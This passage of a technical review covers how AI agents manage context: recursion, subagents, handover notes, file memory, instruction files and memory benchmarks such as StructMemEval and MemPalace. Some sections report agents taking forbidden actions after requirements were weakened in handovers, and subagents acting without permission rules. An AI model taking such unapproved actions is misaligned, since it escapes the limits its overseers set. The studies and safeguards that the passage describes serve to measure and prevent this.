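The methods in these comparisons used different amounts of computation. On OOLONG, a question cost an average of $0.43 with one level of recursion and $0.14 with GPT-5 alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, the summarizing agent was cheaper than the recursive method ($0.57 compared with $0.99), but to save money it used GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, to write the summaries.

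More recursion can also make results worse. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2, partly because the model's code often contained syntax errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated some of the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls and a surge in token use. On a set of problems with interdependent parts, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its math score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the math score to 32.0%, so dividing them badly caused much of the loss.

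### Subagents and teams

In most commercial products, the main agent delegates to *subagents*, each with its own context and tools. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls the main agent an orchestrator. The orchestrator plans the work, creates subagents as needed, and combines their results. Unlike branches, subagents can work in parallel. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 subagents across 1,500 steps. Its successor, K2.6, can direct 300 across 4,000 steps. These figures don't measure accuracy, and Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

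Products also differ in what a subagent can read at the start. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes ordinary subagents that start fresh, "forks" that inherit the main agent's whole context, and teams whose members share a task list. A fork has all the user's rules, but it also has all the clutter and probably any drift that the main agent's history would pass on (Section 4), whereas a fresh subagent starts without any of these.

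*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually large team at Anthropic, in which one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. A shared record of this kind seems essential. Before an earlier proof in September 2026, agents without a shared map of the project had failed because they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026).

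The new team used a third as many output tokens as the September one. But it also used a different model and started with 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so the saving isn't evidence for a particular way of organizing agents. The task also suits delegation unusually well, because a proof checker can confirm each helper's result without relying on the helper's report. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they must deal with one another as peers.

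### Splitting under an equal budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported gains from splitting come from extra computation. Their argument starts from a theorem in information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context, and *M* the messages that agents write on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

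where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from. A model that used its context perfectly would therefore never do better by splitting the task. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, so a good set of messages can be more useful to them than the full text. The theorem also assumes that one agent could have read all of *C*, which isn't true when subagents together read more than fits in a window.

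In the experiments, a single agent and several kinds of multi-agent system had the same number of tokens to reason about questions that require several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a chain of agents 37.6%, and a pair of debating agents 38.0%. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. However, the questions didn't produce long trajectories full of tool results, where separate contexts should help most. So the study is good evidence against splitting short problems, but it provides little evidence about tasks that take hundreds of steps.

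### When a rule doesn't reach the subagent

Separate contexts should protect rules in the main context, because a shorter context needs compaction less often. But each handover to a subagent is another chance to leave a rule out. If the main agent includes a rule in 95% of its instructions to subagents, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 subagents works without it. Unlike after a bad summary, the main agent still has the rule and can include it the next time.

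A subagent may be able to take an action without having been told the rule that restricts it. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, uses a harness in which subagents normally inherit the main agent's tools and permissions, but each one needs self-contained instructions. If the main agent leaves out "ask before deleting", the subagent can delete files and has no instruction to ask first. According to the handbook, some of the main agent's more permissive modes in Claude Code override a stricter setting for the subagent.

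Recursive language models have a related weakness, at least in principle. The main model sees only the opening of the input, so it might miss a rule that appears later unless its code happens to print it.

The handbook recommends that every set of instructions include which actions are allowed. The Fermat team used stronger safeguards that didn't depend on a helper having read a rule. Its sandboxes had no internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.

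### When a requirement arrives as a suggestion

A rule can also reach the next agent in a weaker form. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,296 simulated office tasks with six model configurations. In each task, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified a prerequisite, such as a security approval. A model then wrote a handover note, and another agent chose an action without access to the original policy. In one example, the note mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the agent sent the document.

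| How the note was written | Notes that weakened or lost the requirement | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, but with its structure kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Compressed over several handovers | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |

These rates don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed most of the notes to put pressure on the requirement, and the acting agent's default policy was to proceed despite a mere caveat. The experiment is useful for comparing remedies. The researchers took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and ran each twice. Agents took a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When the notes also stated that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do meanwhile, the rate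 fell to 0%. The statement that the action was blocked mattered most. In a related test, adding it alone cut the rate from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%.

Telling the agent to check its authorization worked nearly as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of runs. But this doesn't change the note, so a later agent that reads it without the same instruction could still make the mistake.

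### When the report leaves out a doubt

Information also gets lost when a subagent returns its result. Suppose a subagent finds two sources that disagree about a date, picks the likelier one and returns "1987". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this loss is built into the usual formats for exchanging results, which have a place for the decision but not for the uncertainty behind it. The main agent then has no reason to treat this date differently from one that every source confirmed.

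This can make an answer much less reliable even if only one report is doubtful. If an answer depends on three reported facts, two of them 95% likely to be right and one 60%, the chance that all three are right is 54%. If the main agent knew which fact was doubtful and a second search could raise it to 95%, the chance would rise to 86%. If it didn't know, it would have to recheck all three or none.

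One remedy is to require the missing information. In *RobotUse* (2026), the main agent gives a subagent a goal and its constraints, and the subagent must report the outcome, the reason for it and any unresolved issues. The main agent must still act on the report, and *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found in controlled tasks that even complete messages can be hard for models to use. Similarly, the agents in Section 1 often continued with an error even though their input contained the evidence against it.

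## Files as memory and how the notes in them are arranged

An agent can also write notes in ordinary files outside its context and read them back with tools, which is called *file memory*. A file remains after a compaction, after a subagent's context ends, and after the session in which the agent wrote it. However, a note has no effect until its text is back in the context, and by then the agent may have no other record to check it against.

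### How a note gets back into the context

Most systems follow the same steps:

1. After a message, a tool result or a whole session, the agent decides whether anything is worth keeping.
2. It creates or edits a file, usually in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists.
3. Later, the harness loads the file automatically, or the agent finds it by listing a folder, searching for a word or following a link from another note.
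4. The text of the file enters the context, and the agent works from that copy.

*IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about digital building models, tests a simple form of file memory. One agent goes through past sessions in order and decides when to update a compact file, memory.md. The harness then automatically loads that file into the system prompt of the agent that answers the questions. The benchmark also tests *vector retrieval*, in which software converts each stored item and the agent's query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the items whose numbers are most similar to the query's.

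Automatic loading guarantees that the agent receives a note, but the note takes up tokens whether or not the current task needs it. Loading 200 note files of 500 tokens each would add 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the task. An index with one 15-token line per file takes only 3,000 tokens, and opening three files adds another 1,500. But with an index, the agent has to recognize that a file is relevant, and it may not look at all. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects with rules for AI contributions. Without a reminder, coding agents opened the file with those rules in 12 of 347 runs.

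How a file enters the context also affects whether its contents survive the next compaction. A file in the system prompt normally survives, but the summary may omit rules from a file that the agent opened with a tool.

### From MemGPT to CLAUDE.md

Many of these ideas come from MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its design borrows from computer operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large disk (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, 2026). MemGPT's context has a fixed size and holds the system instructions, a block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When messages leave the queue, a running summary replaces them. Everything else is kept in outside stores, which the system searches by keyword and by similarity of meaning (Wu, Lin and colleagues, *Memory in the LLM Era*, 2026). The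 model calls tools to edit its notes or search the stores, and the harness warns it when the context is nearly full.

Sheverev and colleagues trace the memory files of current coding agents to MemGPT's main principle, that the agent manages its own memory. The storage has become simpler and is often just a folder of text files. An *instruction file*, such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, contains a project's conventions. People usually write it themselves or edit a model's draft, and the harness loads it at the start of every session. A *progress file*, such as the to-do list that Manus used to keep, records what the agent has done and what remains, so that a later session can resume the work. An agent may also write down what it has learned about the project or the user, and some harnesses save the full history to disk before a compaction.

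### What instruction files change

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve coding tasks. They gave four agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones. The lesser-known projects already had instruction files, averaging 641 words. Each agent attempted each task without a file, with a file its own model had generated, and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

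Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 20–23%. The agents followed the instructions in the generated files, which led to more testing and exploring but not more solved tasks. General overviews of the project didn't help either, so the researchers advise developers to include only what the project's README doesn't already explain.

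Success in this study meant passing tests, which don't check most of the conventions that instruction files are meant to enforce. Results on task success also vary between studies. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites one that found a benefit, another that found shorter running times, and a third that found no difference in correctness.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) used scripts to check whether agents' code changes followed the instructions in each project. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Compliance depended on both the kind of instruction and the agent.

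Developers often assume that a short configuration file works better, or that an important rule should go near the top. McMillan (2026) tested both assumptions in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, using 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", which it never did without the rule. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule to five positions in a 250-line file, and split the instructions across several files. In some sessions, a second file told the agent not to write comments inside functions.

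None of these changes had a detectable effect. The data provide evidence against an effect of length or of the contradictory file, but are inconclusive for position and splitting. The result for position is not very surprising, because moving a rule from the top to the bottom of a 250-line file shifts it by only a few thousand tokens, and in a long session it stays near the start of the context either way.

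Compliance did fall within a session. With each additional function, the odds that the agent would add the comment fell by about 5.6%. If the decline were steady, 90% compliance would drop to about 79% after 15 more functions. But much of the decline came early, with a median first omission at the fourth function, and its shape depended on the task. McMillan noticed the decline only while analyzing the data, so it needs confirmation, but it resembles the instruction drift in Section 4.

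Agents may also follow an outdated instruction file. In an experiment by Xu and Wu, cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex followed one in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix.

### A benchmark for organized notes

An instruction file is usually short enough to load whole. When notes are too long for that, their arrangement may determine what the agent can find and keep up to date. Most tests of memory can't show this, because they ask for facts that a plain search finds well. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, therefore designed tasks that are simple with well-organized notes and nearly impossible without them. Their benchmark, StructMemEval, has four types:

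- *Trees*: messages describe a family or company one relationship at a time, and the agent has to work out how two people are connected.
- *Changing states*: a user moves between cities, for example, and asks about their current neighbors.
- *Totals*: several people pay for one another, and the agent has to calculate who owes whom at the end.
- *Preferences*: a user comments on films, books and games over time, and the agent has to say, for instance, which genre they prefer.

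The main set contains 51 of the longest scenarios. Plain retrieval finds the ten stored passages most similar to the question. EMem is an improved form of retrieval that first breaks the conversation into small statements. Mem0, a popular memory system, has a model extract facts from the conversation and update them, then searches them by similarity. The fourth system, mem-agent, creates and edits its own Markdown files, and its harness cleared the conversation after every message so that it had to answer from those files. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model in every system, the scores, out of 1, were:

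| System | Average | Trees | Changing states | Preferences | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown notes | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Mem0 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| EMem | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Plain retrieval | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Plain retrieval works better than Markdown notes on short tasks. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro calculated debts correctly in all 15 scenarios with 10 transactions when it used retrieval, and in 73% when it used Markdown notes. With 50 transactions, retrieval always failed because ten retrieved passages can't cover 50 separate transactions, while the agent with Markdown notes succeeded in 20% of scenarios.

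The Markdown agent's score also depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.50, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.47, GPT-5.5 0.35 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.27, although all of them are newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the model made about as much difference as switching from Markdown notes to Mem0. The researchers ran each of these four models only once and used every memory system with minimal tuning. They warn against concluding from the scores that one memory system is better than another.

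### One move, one update or three

To find out why agents failed, Shutova and colleagues compared runs with and without a *hint*, a text that explains how a person would organize notes for that type of task. In one scenario, a user who lives in Ubud, on Bali, announces a move to Montreal. Before the move, the agent's files looked like this:

| File | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
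| user.md | Location: Ubud | Location: Ubud; Bali neighbors: Franz, Elif; Montreal neighbors: Marie |
| franz.md | Pianist, neighbor | Pianist |
| elif.md | Teacher, neighbor | Teacher |
| marie.md | Filmmaker, neighbor | Filmmaker |

In both versions, the agent responded to the news by changing the location in user.md to Montreal. With the hint, this one update was enough for the agent to correctly name Marie when the user asked who their neighbor was now. Without the hint, all three people still had the label "neighbor", so the agent counted all three. A correct answer would have required updating Franz's and Elif's files as well.

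The difference grows with every person and every move. Suppose that in the first layout, the agent must update eleven files per move, the user's own and ten neighbors', and that the agent makes each update correctly 98% of the time. After five moves, the chance that every update was correct is 33% in the first layout and 90% in the second, which needs only one update per move. Database designers store each fact in one place for the same reason.

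The researchers report that hints made a bigger difference than the choice between Mem0 and Markdown notes. They give figures for older models, on 42 scenarios with up to five changes of state:

| Model and memory | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Markdown notes | 64% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mem0 | 62% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, Markdown notes | 57% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, Mem0 | 29% | 60% |

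The claim clearly holds for Gemini, where the two systems differed by 2 points and the hints added 15 and 19 points. For GPT-4o mini, the systems differed by 28 points without hints, so the choice of system mattered too. According to the researchers, newer models follow hints better but still often fail to organize their notes without them.

The hint for trees describes a layout in which each person has a file and the agent records every relationship in both people's files. It also includes code for this and instructions for following links without going in circles, so some of the gain may come from better searching. But without the hint, the most common error was recording a relationship in only one direction, which is a fault in the notes themselves.

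### Duplicated and invented records

Hints helped much less with totals. They helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved none of these tasks even with a hint. The main problem was wrong entries, not poor layout or arithmetic. Most often, the agent skipped a transaction. It also recorded one €18 payment by Bob twice, as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub", and merged two museum visits into a single entry with Alice's name and the price Bob had paid. One ledger included a €15 sandwich that Alice had supposedly bought for Bob, although the word "sandwich" appears nowhere in the dataset.

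The agent handled the vast majority of messages correctly, but one bad entry usually makes the final settlement wrong, and better organization can't remove errors like these. If the agent got 3% of transactions wrong, independently of one another, it would succeed in 74% of scenarios with 10 transactions, 54% with 20 and 22% with 50. The actual rates with Gemini 3 Pro were 73%, 67% and 20%.

### Folders with links to the original record

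HORMA, a system that Hsu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Organize then Retrieve*, keeps the original text and splits the work between two models:

1. A manager saves the raw record of each step in a dated folder.
2. It writes short notes in other folders, for instance about a person, an event or the current state of a task. Each note has a date and a reference to the raw record behind it.
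3. When the main agent needs information, a retriever moves through the folders with ordinary commands for listing, searching and opening files.
4. The retriever selects passages until it has enough. The main agent sees only these passages.

Hsu and colleagues improve the manager by comparing which tasks the main agent solves with its full history and which it solves with the notes. Tasks solved only with the full history suggest that the notes lost something, while tasks solved only with the notes suggest that the notes removed clutter. A model turns these comparisons into written advice for the manager. After four rounds on one benchmark, the advice had grown to 63 items.

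Reinforcement learning can improve the retriever as well. Its reward is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / |*C* ∪ *E*|,

where *C* is the text it selected and *E* is the text that contains the evidence. If the evidence is in three notes of equal length and the retriever selects two of them plus two irrelevant ones, the reward is 2/5. It therefore loses reward both for missing evidence and for adding clutter.

The table shows results on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role:

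| What the main agent received | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 55.9% | 20.4% |
| Similar passages from the raw history | 34.8% | 23.2% |
| Similar notes from HORMA's files | 37.8% | 30.2% |
| Notes found by moving through HORMA's folders | 51.6% | 55.9% |

Better notes added 3 and 7 points, and moving through the folders added another 14 and 26. The last two methods both used fewer than 1,000 tokens per question, so the amount of text doesn't explain the gap between them. But the retriever made about five model calls per question, which gave it several chances to search. The comparison doesn't include a retriever that searched the same notes in one flat folder, so we can't tell from it how much the hierarchy contributed.

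On LongMemEval, moving through the folders raised accuracy both for facts that had changed, from 44.9% to 89.7%, and for facts the user had stated in a single session, from 51.4% to 88.6%.

In further tests, removing the written advice lowered the score from 51.6% to 42.2% on LoCoMo and from 55.9% to 43.6% on LongMemEval. With the advice, training a small retriever, Qwen 3.5 4B, raised the LongMemEval score from 40.6% to 58.0%, slightly above the score with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same role. But when the small model had organized the notes, replacing its retriever with Claude's barely helped, because good search couldn't make up for badly organized files.

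In one test, HORMA's advantage was much smaller when the context was slightly larger. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it succeeded in 56.7% of tasks with a limit of 1,950 tokens, compared with 29.1% for an agent that kept only its most recent steps. With a limit of 2,200 tokens, the figures were 73.9% and 70.1%. Both limits are far smaller than current context windows.

### Choosing a structure for each conversation

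If different questions call for different structures, a system could learn to choose among them. *Choosing How to Remember* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) describes FluxMem, which stores each stretch of conversation as a timeline, a graph of people and things and their relationships, or a tree of topics and subtopics. A very small neural network chooses the structure using 12 measurements of the conversation, which cover its length, references to time, relationships and topics. To train the network, the researchers ran the agent with all three structures on past conversations and labeled each example with the structure that worked best.

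On PersonaMem, a set of multiple-choice questions about users and their preferences, FluxMem scored 72.4% with GPT-4.1, and the next best system scored 63.3%. The researchers then removed one structure at a time. These are the results for three of the six question types:

| Version | Recalling facts | Tracking changing preferences | Suggesting new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three structures | 85.3% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
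| No timeline | 80.6% | 62.6% | 40.9% |
| No graph | 78.3% | 63.3% | 34.4% |
| No tree | 79.8% | 61.9% | 35.5% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the timeline matters most for questions that depend on time, but their figures don't show this, since removing the tree hurt preference tracking slightly more than removing the timeline did. Removing a structure also hurt fact recall more than it hurt the tracking of changes. Having several structures seems to help overall, but particular structures don't match neatly with particular kinds of question. Every reduced version still had two structures to choose from, so the test can't show how well one fixed structure would have done.

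### Equal amounts of retrieved text

The main objection to elaborate memory systems is that some of them score higher by returning more text. Sheverev and colleagues tested this with 66 questions about 81 research papers on AI memory. They ran each system first with its normal settings, then with a limit on how many characters it could return. GPT-4.1 mini wrote answers from the returned text for every system except Cognee, which writes its own. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

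| System | What it stores | Normal score | Characters returned | Score with a limit of about 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | Overlapping pieces of the papers | 7.22 | 21,000 | 7.25 |
| Theoria | Claims, grouped by topic and linked to theories | 6.82 | 29,000 | 7.19 |
| Mem0 | Short facts | 5.65 | 6,000 | 6.97 |
| Hindsight | Facts, experiences, profiles and opinions | 6.81 | 19,000 | 6.53 |
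| Cognee | A graph of facts | 6.20 | 282,000 | 5.28 |
| Graphiti | A graph of dated facts, and whole papers | 8.04 | 2,552,000 | 5.27 |

With normal settings, Graphiti scored highest by returning more than a hundred times as much text as simple retrieval. When the amount of returned text was limited, simple retrieval did about as well as Theoria and Mem0, with differences small enough to be chance, and clearly beat the other three systems. The researchers built Theoria themselves, so they had no incentive to find that simple retrieval could match it.

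The limit was only approximate, and the average length of the returned text ranged from 19,000 characters for Hindsight to 59,000 for Graphiti. It also put Graphiti at a disadvantage, because whole papers didn't fit. The researchers stopped Graphiti from returning them, which left only the short facts in its graph. The result shows that the graph wasn't the reason for Graphiti's win, though a graph might still be useful alongside the original text.

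On a second collection, with 98 questions about 252 papers on language-model design, Theoria and Mem0 scored 8.96 and 8.95 at about 50,000 characters, slightly above simple retrieval at 8.72. Adding a keyword search raised all three to between 9.21 and 9.24. The papers contain many distinctive names, such as "Kimi Linear", and a keyword search matches these exactly, while a search by meaning can confuse them with related terms. Theoria took about $30 and 10 hours to process the collection, and simple retrieval took about a minute and a half. Ordinary vector retrieval also accounts for the headline score of MemPalace, described in the next section.

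### Where structure should help

The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of questions. Sheverev and colleagues asked each question only once, about published papers, which don't change, while StructMemEval uses questions about things that change or add up. A question about a single fact requires one passage, and any method that finds it will do. A question about a changing state requires the latest of several similar statements, which a search by meaning alone can't identify. A total requires every record, so a search that returns only the best matches will miss some once there are more records than it returns.

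*Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with project documentation. On questions that required a complete set of items, its graph of labeled records scored 1.00, Mem0 scored 0.18, and a search through flat files scored 0.08. Mem0 had stored the relevant facts but returned only the highest-ranked ones. The systems tied on tasks that suit vector retrieval. The graph is the researchers' own system, but they included tasks on which they expected it to have no advantage.

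*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) compared 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found that none was best everywhere. Graph-based systems handled updated facts most reliably. For questions about time, however, retrieval from the raw history beat most of the memory systems, because condensing the text often removes the order of events. An agent that stores only the current state may be unable to say what was true last month. The most structured systems also took far longer to build and search, often without a matching gain in accuracy.

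Structuring notes is unlikely to help when little carries over from one task to the next. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on separate science and math problems with several kinds of memory, including a Markdown file, vector retrieval and a graph. With 40 problems per condition, none was clearly better than no memory.

All these tests scored answers, not whether an agent followed a user's rules. A rule such as "ask before deleting" is a short fact, so it hardly needs a hierarchy of folders. But the agent may get no cue to search for it, so it belongs in a file that the harness always loads, and software should also enforce it where possible. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt.

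## Memory palaces and arrangement by place

Folders and graphs usually arrange an agent's notes by subject. A *memory palace* arranges them by place, after a technique that ancient orators used to memorize speeches. Developers who borrow the idea rely on one or more of these claims:

- *Labels narrow a search.* If every note carries the name of a room, software can search one room instead of the whole store.
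- *Coordinates answer spatial questions.* An agent that records where it saw something can work out what is nearby or behind a wall.
- *Place helps recall of non-spatial content.* A fact about tax law is easier to find again if it has a spot in an imaginary kitchen.

The human technique depends on the claim about non-spatial content, which has the least support in tests with language models.

### The method of loci in people

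Ondřej (2025), in *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, a review of 83 experimental studies, describes the *method of loci* in four steps:

1. Choose a space with distinct locations, such as a house.
2. Form a vivid, often strange, mental image of each item to remember.
3. Link each image to one location.
4. To recall the items, walk through the space in imagination along a fixed route and look at each location.

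Ondřej pooled results from 3,006 adults who memorized material and immediately recalled it in order. Compared with rehearsal (repeating the items), the memory palace method had an effect of *d* = 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.25. *d* is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, 0.88 means that the average user of the method scores higher than about 81% of people who rehearse.

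The true effect may be much smaller. Ondřej found very strong signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. Two standard corrections for inflated results in small studies gave 0.04, which is almost no effect, and an implausible 8.24. Studies of young adults gave an estimate of only 0.42, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.80. The results for older adults come from comparing people before and after training, so ordinary practice may account for some of their gain. Ondřej rates the quality of the evidence as low to very low.

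The method may work by using the brain's system for spatial memory. Brain scans of people using the method show activity in regions that also support navigation, including the hippocampus. In one experiment, people recalled objects better when they associated each one with a fixed location in a virtual environment. But another study found that people didn't need to imagine moving through the space. Two experiments also found the method about as good as the *pegword* technique, which links items to a memorized list of words instead of places, though a third found that places worked better. Vivid images and a fixed order may therefore account for much of the benefit.

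### What would have to carry over to a language model

A language model would benefit from memory palaces in the way people do only if it could also lose access to words it had once learned. An agent's files keep every word exactly, so an agent with good files fails for other reasons: it doesn't look, it looks in the wrong file, or it retrieves so much text that the useful part is hard to pick out. Memory palaces do little to help people recognize items that are in front of them, and an agent that has opened the right file is in much the same position.

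The fixed route might be more useful. A person who walks the whole route comes across every item, including ones they had forgotten to look for. This would help an agent that doesn't realize it is missing a rule. But an agent that visited every room would have to read every note, which would use as many tokens as loading them all. A numbered checklist would also give the agent a fixed order, without the imaginary building.

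Finally, place would have to work better than other kinds of label. Dey and Viradecha (2026) argue in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* that it can't improve a vector search, because the software compares lists of numbers and has nothing like a hippocampus. This is convincing for the search software, but the model itself might still choose better between "kitchen" and "attic" than between "group 1" and "group 2", since it has learned from a great deal of text about places. Only an experiment could show whether it does.

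### How MemPalace stores and finds text

The best-known attempt to build a memory palace for AI is MemPalace, free software that the actor Milla Jovovich and Ben Sigman released in April 2026. Within two weeks, more than 47,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Dey and Viradecha examined its code and found that the palace is a set of labels:

| Part of the palace | What it represents | What the software stores |
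|---|---|---|
| Wing | A person or project | A label on each piece of text |
| Room | A topic | A second label |
| Closet (added later) | A shelf in a room | A short index entry that points to drawers |
| Drawer | One memory | The original text |

All the drawers are in a single collection, with no position and no distance between them. WPP's *Inside the MemPalace*, a test by a data scientist at the advertising group WPP, gives the example of a designer with two clients, a bakery and a fitness app. Each client has a wing, and each wing has a room for brand identity. Suppose the designer's agent needs to know which fonts the bakery dislikes:

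1. The agent calls the search tool with its question and, if it chooses, the name of a wing or room.
2. The software ignores every drawer with a different label.
3. It ranks the remaining drawers by how similar their meaning is to the question.
4. It returns the best matches, word for word.

Renaming the bakery's wing "client 1" would not change which drawers pass the filter. The search is the vector retrieval described in Section 8 with an optional filter, a standard feature of vector databases.

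### What Recall@5 measures

MemPalace became famous for a score of 96.6% *Recall@5* on the 500 LongMemEval questions about long conversations. *Recall@k* measures whether a search finds the right text among its first *k* results. In the strict version, the score for one question is

|*R*ₖ ∩ *E*| / |*E*|,

where *R*ₖ is the set of the first *k* results and *E* is the set of items that contain the evidence. MemPalace uses a more generous version, in which a question counts as a full success if at least one of the five results comes from a conversation with the answer. If the evidence is in three conversations and the search finds one, the strict score is 1/3 and the generous score is 1.

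Dey and Viradecha list these results:

| Version of MemPalace | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| Original text, no palace structure | 96.6% |
| Room-based boosting | 89.4% |
| Compressed text | 84.2% |
| Original text with extra ranking rules, 450 questions | 98.4% |

The famous score therefore comes from the version without the palace. Using the rooms lowered the score by 7.2 points, or 36 questions. The extra ranking rules that helped were for matching keywords, dates and statements of preference. The developers tuned these rules on the other 50 questions, so the 98.4% score is a fair measure of them.

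Finding the right text is also easier than answering the question. Dey and Viradecha report that MemPalace's accuracy on full question answering is about 67%, but they don't describe in their main text how it was measured. TechEmpower's *Structural Memory Evaluation*, from a project that maintains a modified MemPalace, used 150 LongMemEval questions. The search reached 92.7% Recall@5, but the model o4-mini answered only 58.0% of the questions correctly from the results.

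Incomplete evidence seems to explain much of the gap. Claude Opus answered 57% of questions correctly when given five search results and 74% when given 20. In a separate run on all 500 questions, it reached 87% when given exactly the right conversations. A search that finds only one of three necessary conversations counts as a success under generous Recall@5, but the model still can't answer the question.

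### When labels help a search

Let *s* be the chance that a search of the whole store succeeds, *r* the chance that a search of the correct room succeeds, and *c* the chance that the agent picks the correct room. A strict filter succeeds with probability *c* × *r*, because a drawer in another room can't appear in the results. Filtering therefore helps only if

*c* × *r* > *s*.

If searching the whole store succeeds 96.6% of the time, an agent that searches only one room must pick the correct room more than 96.6% of the time to do better, even if the search within that room never fails. If searching the whole store succeeds 60% of the time and searching the correct room succeeds 90% of the time, the agent needs to pick correctly just over two thirds of the time. Labels are most useful when plain search is weak and the right label is obvious. MemPalace's room-based boosting may be less strict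 than a filter, but wrong labels could have lowered its score in a similar way.

WPP compared MemPalace with a plain vector search on another set of questions, whose answers are in known passages. Both used the same small model to represent meaning. The correct sentences appeared in the top five results 83.8% of the time with MemPalace and 84.8% with plain search. WPP concludes that the published 96.6% did not hold up, but that figure came from a different benchmark, so the lower score doesn't contradict it. The comparison with plain search is more informative, and suggests that the structure added nothing at default settings on passages with no natural division into projects or people.

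Labels can help a lot when they match the task. In *SpatialMem*, Zheng, Chen and Li (2026) gave an agent photographs and asked it to estimate sizes and distances with a choice of vision tools. SpatialMem records which sequences of tools worked and, despite its name, sorts them by scene (indoor or outdoor) and task (object size, distance between objects, or distance from the camera) rather than by location. They counted an estimate as correct if it was between 0.8 and 1.25 times the true value.

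| Memory | Indoor | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 68.9% |
| No labels | 51.7% | 64.3% |
| Scene labels only | 51.6% | 65.5% |
| Task labels only | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| Scene and task labels | 61.8% | 75.5% |

Outdoors, the agent scored lower with an unlabeled memory than with no memory, probably because it copied tools that had worked on a different kind of problem. (The paper's text gives the outdoor score without labels as 65.5% instead of 64.3%.) Task labels accounted for most of the gain, and six groups were enough.

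The benefit also depended on accurate feedback. An agent that learned during the test beat the one without memory when it received the true answers afterward. When another model judged its attempts instead, the gain almost disappeared indoors and became a loss outdoors. Zheng and colleagues caution that their fixed categories limit how far the method carries over to long text tasks such as writing code.

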